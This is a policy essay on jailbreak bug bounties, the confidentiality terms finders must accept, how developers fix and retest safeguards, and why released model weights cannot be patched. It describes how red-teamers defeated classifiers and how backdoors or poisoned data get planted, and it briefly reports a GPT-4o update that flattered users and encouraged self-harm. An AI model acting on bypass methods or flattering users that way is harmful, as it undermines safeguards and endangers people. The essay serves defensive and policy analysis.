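Anthropic's first bounty was open only to people the company had selected. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that applicants had until 16 August, about a week after the announcement, to apply. Anthropic's *Model safety bug bounty* defined a universal jailbreak as one that got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* cited Anthropic's estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months looking for one. None got the model to answer all ten questions with a single jailbreak.

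One team found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, participants attacked a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose classifiers were meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 for passing all eight levels and $20,000 for doing so with a universal jailbreak. HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 interactions. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the team with the universal jailbreak and three others.

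Anthropic then invited people from its first program to attack classifiers it had not yet released, as it announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. It also ran a public bounty for Claude Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, citing Anthropic's own technical report, reports that about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreaks and two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks.

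OpenAI has run similar contests since July 2025. Its *Bio bug bounty* (2025) covered ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and used ten questions about biology and chemistry. OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the agent to answer all ten, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered with several prompts. The *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) had the same prizes, but the winning prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI cut the list to five biology questions and limited testing to its Codex Desktop application, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

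On 9 July 2026 OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 contest into a standing private program and doubled the reward. It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier contests. The larger reward does not show whether anyone won either, because OpenAI might have raised it after receiving no winning entries or after receiving some it found valuable.

### An open program for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, by contrast, is unpaid and requires no NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders can publish a jailbreak after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. They are also explicitly free to report it to other affected developers.

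Anthropic announced the program on 30 June 2026, as the US government lifted the export controls it had imposed after learning of Amazon's bypass. It said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also said that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", so it wanted to learn of major ones before criminals found them.

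Anthropic repeated its invitation to submit jailbreaks when it published the draft CJS scale, but did not set out the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the terms dates from August, so a finder who intends to publish should check the current policy on HackerOne and keep a dated copy. For its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic promises that policy changes will not affect vulnerabilities people have already disclosed. A finder could ask for the same assurance for jailbreaks.

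Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and biology programs to the government's intervention, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The subjects also differ, because publishing a software vulnerability can help users protect themselves, while publishing a method for making a pathogen gives the public little it can use for protection. That is a good reason for stricter terms in biology, but it does not determine how strict they should be.

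### The dispute over silence

Participants in Anthropic's biology program may tell the public that the program exists and that they are in it. They need Anthropic's express consent to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", or details of the classifiers or models tested. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that terms this broad protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. Outsiders cannot learn how often finders defeat a model's safeguards or how long developers take to respond. A finder whose jailbreak works on several companies' models also has no clear right to warn the others. The essay quotes Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", particularly when payment is uncertain.

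The secrecy is also one-sided. Anthropic reserves the right to use, share and publish the data participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore publish an account of a participant's jailbreak, and the participant would have no right to correct it. By contrast, when Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other people's open-source software, it publishes the details once the disclosure period for each has ended. It had reported 5,087 such vulnerabilities by 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

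Outside scrutiny can work in a developer's favour too. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* reports that, after the government restricted Fable 5, Moussouris said she was the only external expert to have read the report behind the decision. She publicly disputed that the report described a jailbreak. If she had been bound by an NDA like those in the biology bounties, she would have needed permission to say so.

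Some finders stay away from bounties with confidentiality terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite complaints on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from a user with relevant interests who said that signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". Others post their jailbreaks on X. A few forum comments are not enough to tell how many skilled people refuse to take part, but whenever someone posts a working jailbreak instead of reporting it, the developer loses the chance to fix the flaw before it becomes public.

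Barton-Cooper and Gleave overlook one way for people outside the bounty programs to report vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) provides a form for universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. Neither the form nor Anthropic's email address for reporting jailbreaks gives anyone permission to test.

Anthropic's program page gives only one reason for the NDA, "to protect Program confidentiality". A stronger reason is that a biological jailbreak can stay dangerous after a fix. Few fixes are complete, so someone who has the original prompt can try variations until one works. The same prompt may also work on another company's model, or on released weights that can't be withdrawn. The answers obtained with the jailbreak are a separate danger, because correct instructions stay usable even if the model is fixed or taken offline.

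These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions secret, perhaps permanently. They are much weaker reasons to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak in March and the developer fixed it in May. An attacker gains little from those dates, but a government or business choosing a model could learn a good deal from them.

### Time limits and exceptions

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose NDAs that permanently cover harmful answers and full prompts but let finders describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a reasonable disclosure period has passed. Finders could also report the jailbreak to government institutions and to other developers whose models it affects.

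Suppose a participant reports a universal biology jailbreak on 1 March, finds that it also works on a competitor's model, and learns on 1 May that the developer has fixed it. Under Anthropic's current terms, the participant would need consent to warn the competitor in March, and also to say publicly in May that the jailbreak had existed. Under the proposed terms, they could warn the competitor and a government body straight away. In May they could publish the date of the report, the general type of weakness and how long the fix took.

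The exception that lets finders warn competitors has the strongest case, and Anthropic's statements support it. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process for developers to tell each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. In its security bounty, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. But competitors would have to keep the prompt secret too, and each additional recipient increases the chance of a leak. A finder may also break a competitor's usage rules by checking whether its model is affected, so the exception should let finders send a warning without checking. A central clearinghouse could take over this work.

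Letting finders tell governments is riskier for developers. Because of Amazon's report on Fable 5, users lost access to the model for more than two weeks, and a developer might reasonably fear that a finder's unsupported claim would have the same effect. The terms could name the agencies that may receive reports and require the finder to tell the developer at the same time, so that the developer could send its own assessment. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, but it judges which ones are significant. The exception would let finders notify officials when they disagreed with that judgment.

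The time limit is hardest to apply when the developer has no fix. If the finder announces that a biological jailbreak still works, attackers would learn that it is worth searching for, and even a general description might help them find it sooner. Yet if the NDA lasts until the developer declares the flaw fixed, the developer can keep the finder silent forever by doing nothing. One solution would be to let an independent body extend the period for stated reasons, and to let the finder tell governments and affected competitors in the meantime. Developers could adopt the exceptions now, and also agree now to allow publication after a fix, since neither depends on such a body.

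### What a bounty result proves

A winning entry proves that someone could defeat a particular version of a model, through a particular interface, on the developer's chosen questions. A contest without a winner proves much less, and how much depends on how long people tried, how skilled they were and what they were allowed to attack.

A simple model shows how little a short contest can rule out. If finding a universal jailbreak takes an average of T hours of effort, and each hour is equally likely to succeed, the chance that H hours produce no winner is:

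P(no winner) = e^(−H/T)

Participants in the public bounty for Fable 5 spent about 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, and none found one. If finding one took 1,000 hours on average, the chance of this result would be 37%. The chance would be about 14% if the average were 500 hours, and 5% if it were about 330 hours. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than a few hundred hours to find, but five people working full time would put in 1,000 hours in five weeks.

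Even this reading is generous, because the model holds only if future attackers resemble the participants. The total of about 100,000 attempts is also weaker evidence than it seems, since many may have been variations on a few ideas, and someone with a new idea might succeed within a few hours.

Anthropic's first two contests suggest how quickly a result can go out of date. In the first, testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In the second, a public challenge, one was found within eight days. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic changed the system between the contests, and the public challenge had more participants and fewer questions. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier version was impractical to deploy, and the new one was similarly robust in automated tests.

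How a bounty defines success also matters. Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty counted only universal jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the ten questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. Anthropic's automated tests support his point. The classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, which still left hundreds of successful prompts. A developer that reports "no universal jailbreak" should also report how many questions the best entry answered.

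The bounty program 0DIN claims in *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* that eleven techniques already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5. 0DIN sells its knowledge of such techniques, so it has an interest in the claim. The techniques may also work only on some requests. The claim is compatible with Anthropic's result, since a contest for universal jailbreaks can end without a winner even when many narrower ones work.

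Non-disclosure agreements make the results of bug bounties harder to judge, because outsiders usually learn a result only if the developer announces it. If a developer says nothing about a contest, it could be because nobody won, because someone won and the developer is still working on a fix, or because the developer would rather not discuss it.

### The price of a finding

The advertised prizes are small relative to the labour involved. The $15,000 prize in Anthropic's first bounty, which no one won, would have come to about $5 for each of the 3,000 hours that participants spent. The public challenge paid $55,000, or about $162 per participant, although the four winning teams averaged $13,750.

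A finder who spends 500 hours on a $25,000 contest with a 10% chance of winning has expected pay of $5 an hour. OpenAI's increase to $50,000 raises that to $10, still far below what a skilled security tester could charge. Partial awards would help, but a finder cannot count on awards made at the developer's discretion.

This arrangement favours the developer, which pays for successful entries and gets most of the unsuccessful work free, including evidence that many approaches failed. But the low expected pay could push some finders towards other buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic itself has warned that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

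Public credit can make up part of the difference, since a finder who publishes a notable jailbreak may gain work or standing. An NDA removes that benefit too. The Fable 5 cyber program gives finders credit but doesn't pay them, while the biology bounties offer a chance of payment but don't let finders publish. Developers who want secrecy in biology should pay for it by guaranteeing awards for partial results and paying fees to testers whose careful work finds nothing.

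## Fixing a hosted model and checking the fix

A software patch replaces faulty code, but developers usually fix a hosted model without changing its weights. They instead change something around the model, such as who may use it, what instructions it receives or which answers reach the user. Retraining the model is slower and can unintentionally alter other behaviour. Developers often combine fixes. For example, they might suspend the accounts using a jailbreak and block its exact wording on the first day, then release a retrained classifier a few weeks later.

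### Remedies from fastest to slowest

Developers rarely publish repair times, so most of the times below are estimates. Those for interfaces and classifiers reflect the cases that follow.

| Remedy | Typical time | What it blocks | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account action | Minutes to hours | One attacker's access | Researchers and defenders may lose access too |
| Filter rule | Hours | Known prompts and close copies | Small, unless ordinary text matches the rule |
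| Changed system prompt or interface | A day to a few weeks | One route into or out of the model | Restricted features or extra confirmations |
| Retrained classifier | Days to weeks | A class of similar attacks | More harmless requests blocked |
| Further safety training | Weeks | Harmful answers to many kinds of request | More refusals, or changes in unrelated behaviour |
| New model | Months | Possibly whole families of attack | Deployers have to retest their products, and new flaws may appear |

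A provider can act against an account without banning it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also lists closer monitoring, stricter blocking and loss of access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities. OpenAI calls enforcement against accounts "a coarse tool" because its automated systems may flag people doing valuable defensive work. A business that serves many people through one API account can attach an identifier to each person, so that OpenAI can act against one without cutting off the rest.

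A ban leaves the flaw in place for anyone else who knows the technique, but it is more useful against someone still developing an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes months of testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By the end, finding a universal attack meant triggering many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned. UK AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off bans for them.

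Changes to the interface can be quick when part of the problem is ordinary software. In 2025 CAISI found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the model. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. System prompts are also easy to change, and OpenAI puts its rules for when ChatGPT must ask for confirmation there partly so that it can update them quickly. But a jailbreak may stop the model from following these rules.

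Retraining a classifier takes longer because the developer has to assemble examples, train on them and check what else the classifier now blocks. Anthropic generates its examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about harmful and permitted content, so it can respond to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new examples. In June 2026, Anthropic took a little over two weeks to release a new classifier in response to Amazon's report on Fable 5, and the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often.

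Repairing that kind of side effect can take longer than the original fix. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. A less capable model answers blocked requests, so a student asking about cell biology gets a weaker reply. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. The update arrived two months after launch and cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

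A classifier can produce fewer false positives because its developer has decided to allow more uses, even if it has not become more accurate. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, but attributes this partly to a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier safeguards blocked.

### How well fixes generalise

Attackers can reword a blocked prompt, so in *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak from a single example. They used six known types and three models. For each type, a language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on the example, and the researchers used these to build five defences. They then measured how often new attacks of the same type succeeded, and how often modified versions did.

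The best defence was a retrained input classifier. It cut the success rate of the same attacks more than 240-fold and that of modified attacks more than 15-fold, with very little increase in refusals of harmless requests. Filter rules also worked well on the same attacks but lost much more of their effect on modified ones. Without the generated variations, about 12% of all attacks still got past the retrained classifier, compared with about 1.3% when it had the full set.

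These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who argue, against Google, that fixing a jailbreak need not take years. However, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the modified attacks were prepared in advance, whereas a real attacker can study a fix and design around it. They also warn against relying on quick fixes alone where one harmful answer could cause great damage, since the fix would come too late.

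By January 2026 Anthropic had tested four generations of classifiers against human attackers. The first checked questions and answers separately, and attackers got past it by eliciting answers that looked harmless without the question. Later systems read both together. The last also used the main model's internal signals for a first check that needed little compute, and passed only suspicious conversations to a separate classifier.

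Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
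|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Internal signals, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find. Anthropic emphasises that this system refuses 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the classifiers it described in 2025. But Anthropic's rebuilt version of those classifiers refused 0.073%, so much of the improvement came before the newer designs.

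The evidence that the last system is harder to break is encouraging but weak. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. Even if every attempt were independent, the chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%.

No jailbreak in these tests answered all eight questions in sufficient detail, so CNAS is correct that Anthropic's method "achieved zero universal jailbreaks" if "universal" means all eight. But a footnote in Anthropic's paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and the high-risk vulnerability found in the last system meets that definition. CNAS also describes these tests as the first with this result, but bounty participants had already failed to find a jailbreak for all eight questions in the third system. Experts working outside the bounty later found universal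 jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

In later tests too, fixing known attacks did not prevent new ones. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of the cybersecurity tasks in CyberGym, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each one before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

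Fixes can still make attacks much harder. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* gives times consistent with this figure, from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but also reports that testers broke every system they tried.

### What a retest can show

The first section calculated a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would get past a fix that blocks 99% of them. That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. For example, a fix might block 99% of attempts on average by always blocking 99 of 100 known prompts and always missing the other. Someone who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times then has a 1% chance of success, while someone who sends each prompt once is certain to succeed. Attackers also learn from refusals,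 which makes their later attempts more likely to work, and account bans may stop them before they reach 100. The 63% figure is therefore useful as a warning about repeated attempts, but not as a forecast. Developers should report results for each prompt as well as the average, because an average can hide a prompt that still works every time.

A small retest leaves a lot of uncertainty too. If a finder repeats an attack 20 times after a fix and it never succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which

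(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. At that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within five independent tries. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

The 20 failures are stronger evidence of a fix if the attack used to succeed often. If it succeeded 28% of the time, like the example in the section on writing a report, the chance of 20 failures without any fix would be about 0.1%, so something has almost certainly changed. If it succeeded 10% of the time, that chance would be about 12%, and the developer may have fixed nothing.

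Neither calculation covers prompts that the finder did not test. The original prompt could fail three hundred times just because a filter rule matches its wording. The finder can hold back variants of the prompt, as Transluce does, and use them to check whether the fix covers other wordings.

### Regressions

A regression occurs when an update makes a model or its safeguards worse at something they used to do well. A fixed jailbreak may start working again, or the model may answer harmful requests that the previous version refused.

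Some regressions come from attempts to make a model more useful. In OpenAI's tests of severe biology requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, so unsafe answers became about a third more common. The share of harmless biology requests that the model handled without needless refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI tested the model without its classifiers, which may catch many of the additional unsafe answers.

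Anthropic had a similar result with Claude Mythos 5.1, which seldom refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website, improved the model's behaviour. Deployers who use the API and write their own system prompts may not get the same benefit.

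A regression can also occur without any change to the model or its classifiers. Anthropic found during testing that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, and it recommends testing the whole system end to end. UK AISI found configuration faults at OpenAI that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. If an engineer accidentally routes one product's traffic around a classifier, every jailbreak the classifier used to stop may work again in that product. Developers therefore need to rerun old attacks after routing and configuration changes as well as model updates.

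### Silent fixes

Developers sometimes change a safeguard without telling the finder or the public. They have a reason to keep quiet while a fix is still reaching all of their products, because an announcement could lead attackers to the ones that remain exposed. But a finder who never hears about the fix doesn't know when to retest, and may mistake its effect for random variation or assume that the developer ignored the report.

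Invisible safeguards make this even harder. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that the model would give less effective help with some AI model development without notifying the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind. Zvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours after strong criticism, and that users now see when a classifier has moved them to another model.

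A developer could use the same methods to fix a reported jailbreak, although those safeguards were not introduced in response to one. Attackers would get less information about what triggers the safeguard. But neither a finder nor an honest user who receives a poor answer could tell whether the safeguard intervened or the model made a mistake. The developer can avoid most of this problem by telling the finder privately what changed and when.

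### When to call a flaw resolved

Developers can use "resolved" to mean that they have changed something, that the original prompt no longer works, or that similar prompts no longer work either. The finder needs to know which, particularly if the end of the embargo depends on the vulnerability being resolved.

A useful notice would state the model version, the interface, the number of attempts, the test for success and the date. For example, it might read, "On 4 May the original prompt failed in all 300 attempts through the public API. Fifty new variants, tried ten times each, produced two successes in total." It would also report how the fix affects harmless requests, since a developer can stop almost any jailbreak by blocking the whole subject. It would give a date for the next retest and commit to an earlier one if the model, its classifiers or its configuration changed. The public version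 can leave out the prompts.

The reported status of a fix should include who retested it. After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. "Mitigated, awaiting independent retest" would describe such a case more accurately than "resolved".

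Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers set their own timetables for safeguard updates, and they want an independent body to publish how long each model's fixes take. Those figures would be comparable only if every developer stopped timing at the same point. Otherwise, a company that blocked one prompt in an afternoon would appear to outperform a company that spent two weeks blocking the whole class of attack.

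## Why released weights cannot be patched and what disclosure can still do

When a developer fixes a hosted model, it changes the one copy that everybody uses. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released that August. OpenAI can publish a better version, but it cannot withdraw the copies that people already have.

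Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than three million a month. Many of these probably come from automated systems fetching the same file again, so there are fewer separate copies. But even if only 100,000 copies existed and their owners deleted 99.9% of them, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could make more.

### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

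A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its released model and upload the corrected weights. Software companies deliver patches through app stores and automatic updates, but Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that no established system does this for models. Someone who runs a model offline may never hear of the new version, and the work needed to switch to it varies among those who do.

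| Copy of the model | What its owner has to do to get the fix |
|---|---|
| Original download | Download the new weights and retest any product that uses them |
| Compressed or converted version | Wait for whoever made it to convert the new weights |
| Fine-tuned descendant, which someone has trained further on their own data | Repeat the training on the new weights |
| Merge, which combines the weights of several models | Repeat the merge with the corrected model |

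Converted copies of a model can themselves be converted. The Hugging Face user 66ton99 offers a version of gpt-oss-120b for MLX, Apple's machine-learning software. 66ton99 made it from a copy already repackaged for LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers. A correction from OpenAI would reach this version only if someone updated the LM Studio copy and 66ton99 then repeated the conversion. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page also directs users to Ollama, which runs models on personal computers too, and NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* page offers the model under NVIDIA's own licence terms.

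A much smaller model can also have many descendants. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced the use of a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. People had downloaded it more than 655,000 times and fine-tuned it into 24 other models. It also ran in 82 applications on Hugging Face, and its name appeared in the code of 449 projects on GitHub.

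Adding safeguards around the weights does not solve the problem. A developer can release a classifier with its model, but users can choose not to run it. The classifier can still prevent accidental misuse and give deployers something to build on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), further training, whether malicious or well meant, can also undo a model's safety training, and in some studies fewer than 100 examples were enough.

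Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon also has good reason to keep the version that can be jailbroken. Zingg and colleagues observe that updates by honest users don't protect anyone from that person. Releasing a corrected version leaves the old one available.

### Flaws in the weights and flaws in the software around them

Some of the flaws that finders report in downloadable models are not in the weights at all, and these are much easier to fix.

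| Flaw | Who is most at risk | What can help after release |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | People outside the system | Filters on hosted copies; a better successor |
| Memorised personal data | People whose details are in the weights | Filters on hosted copies; a successor trained without the data |
| Backdoor introduced during training | People who use the model | Switching to another model |
| Backdoor in an altered copy | People who use that copy | Removing it and downloading the original |
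| Malicious code in a model file | Whoever loads the file | Removing the file or the code in it |
| Bug in software that loads or serves the model | Whoever runs the software | An ordinary patch |

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. An attacker can introduce one by planting a few documents where a developer is likely to collect training data, or by altering the weights and posting them under the original model's name. Users can detect an altered copy by comparing its hash, a short code computed from the file, with the one the developer published. This check doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already there when the developer computed the hash. Zingg and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has the weights.

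Releasing a model's weights has less effect on whether memorised personal data leaks than on what can be done about it. Researchers have extracted training text from closed models too, and Zingg and colleagues report that tests for whether a particular text was in the training data work only slightly better on released models. But the developer of a hosted model can block the output for everyone, while someone whose address is in released weights has no remedy unless people stop using them.

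Some models come as files in pickle, a Python format that can run malicious code as soon as someone loads the file. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and suspicious pickle files, whereas Kaggle, another model-sharing site, does not publicly document doing so, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) provides security advisories for four examples of real-world malware that its researchers discovered in model files. Converting a file to a format that stores only numbers removes the code but does not change the weights, so any jailbreak that worked before will still work.

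Finders can report a bug in the software that loads or serves a model through the ordinary disclosure process. The maintainers release a corrected version, and the bug can get a CVE identifier, as flaws in LangChain have. If a finder discovers flaws in both a model's weights and the software that runs it, it makes sense to report them separately so the software patch doesn't have to wait for a decision about the weights.

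### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Because developers cannot correct released weights, researchers have looked for safeguards that stay in place when users modify a model. One approach is to make refusal training harder to undo. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested this approach on 21 models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

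The team tried nine kinds of modification on each model. For each combination of model and modification, software tried 40 settings, and the team kept the most damaging one that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They then gave the modified model harmful requests and rated its answers from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied. Every model, including the five with extra protection, scored above 0.74 under its most damaging modification.

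Hossain and colleagues also cite a large gap between the claimed and independently confirmed strength of such safeguards. Inventors often say their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. Independent testers have confirmed several hundred steps at most.

Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword search identified suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them before removal. The stricter version removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from the final stage. Filtering used less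 than 1% as much computing power as training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they had missed. The models still substantially resisted after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (fragments of text) of relevant science. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models with safeguards added after training. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard.

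These are the best results so far for any safeguard on released weights, but they have several limits:

- The tests used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They did not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.
- Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which is cheap enough for an individual. A well-funded group could train for much longer, so the experiment gives a minimum cost for an attack and not a maximum.
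- O'Brien and colleagues tested their own safeguard, and independent testers have often broken others sooner than their inventors did.
- The filtered models could still answer questions when given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard prevented this, but nothing the team tried withstood further training combined with such a passage.

On the last point, O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the passage could read it without a model's help. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model helps mainly by combining many sources.

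Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one version was ineffective on gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering works best for whole scientific fields and poorly for general tendencies such as producing toxic language. It is uncertain whether filtering could work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer has to choose what to filter before training, so a report about a released model can improve only a later one.

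### What a report can achieve after release

Many people use released models through companies that host them. These companies can add a classifier or filter rule to their own copies, which protects everyone who uses those copies, as it would with a closed model. The developer may not know who all the hosts are, so the finder should also contact the largest ones. An attacker can switch to a private copy, but needs suitable hardware and enough skill to run it. These requirements matter most for the largest models, which take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

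Warnings to deployers are most useful for flaws that put the deployers themselves at risk. A company that learns of a backdoor in its customer-service model can switch to another model, and one that learns of a prompt injection can limit what its model can do. A company has less reason to act on a warning about a weapons jailbreak, although it can still add a filter.

The developer can also use the report to improve the next model and to check that the same attack no longer works on it. Most users will switch to the new model if it is better at their work, so adding useful features may move them to the fixed version faster than a warning would. Deployers who fine-tune the new model need to repeat the safety tests, because their training may weaken the fix.

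### Notices on model hubs

A model hub such as Hugging Face is the obvious place for a warning because almost everyone who wants a model visits the model's page there or downloads it from the hub automatically. The developer can add a notice to the model card, and the hub can display its own flag, restrict downloads or remove the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes removing a model as a significant barrier to casual users who would misuse it, but not to motivated ones, who can look for copies elsewhere. Removal also makes it harder for researchers to study the flaw and for deployers to check whether it affects them. It is therefore easier to justify for an altered copy with a backdoor, which nobody needs, than for a popular model with a jailbreak.

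The evidence on flags is discouraging. Nguyen and colleagues studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had publicly flagged, mainly for unsafe files or backdoors. They found 3,757 of these models (22%) named in the code of public GitHub projects. The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in more than 1,200 applications. The researchers found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they analysed, that developers had verified a model's origin or made it safe before loading it.

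These figures show that flagged models stay in use, but not how much difference the flags make. Some developers may have chosen a model before anyone flagged it, others may have seen the flag and chosen a different model, and some of the code may never run. Still, the flags warned developers of dangers to their own computers, so a notice about a jailbreak, which mostly endangers other people, will probably have less effect.

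Hubs could make notices harder to miss. Software that downloads a model automatically could display the notice, since the person running the model may never open its page. Hugging Face also records which model a descendant comes from, if the uploader states it. Nguyen and colleagues used these records to trace the flagged models, and Hugging Face could use them to copy a notice to every listed descendant. For example, the page for 66ton99's version lists gpt-oss-120b as its base model, so a notice about gpt-oss-120b could appear there too.

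This would miss models whose uploaders did not name the original. Tse and colleagues describe methods for inferring a model's ancestry from its weights, but say that people can defeat these methods with some effort. They also report that usage restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version of a model, and warnings could too. Further training may also have removed the flaw from a descendant, so a copied notice should say that the original has the flaw and that nobody has tested the descendant.

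### What an embargo is for when no fix will come

An embargo normally gives the vendor time to prepare a patch, but released weights cannot be patched. People who find software flaws face a similar problem with old devices, such as a router whose manufacturer no longer supports it. No patch will come, so the useful advice is to replace the router or disconnect it. Briefly delaying disclosure can still help, for instance by giving internet providers time to identify and warn customers who have one.

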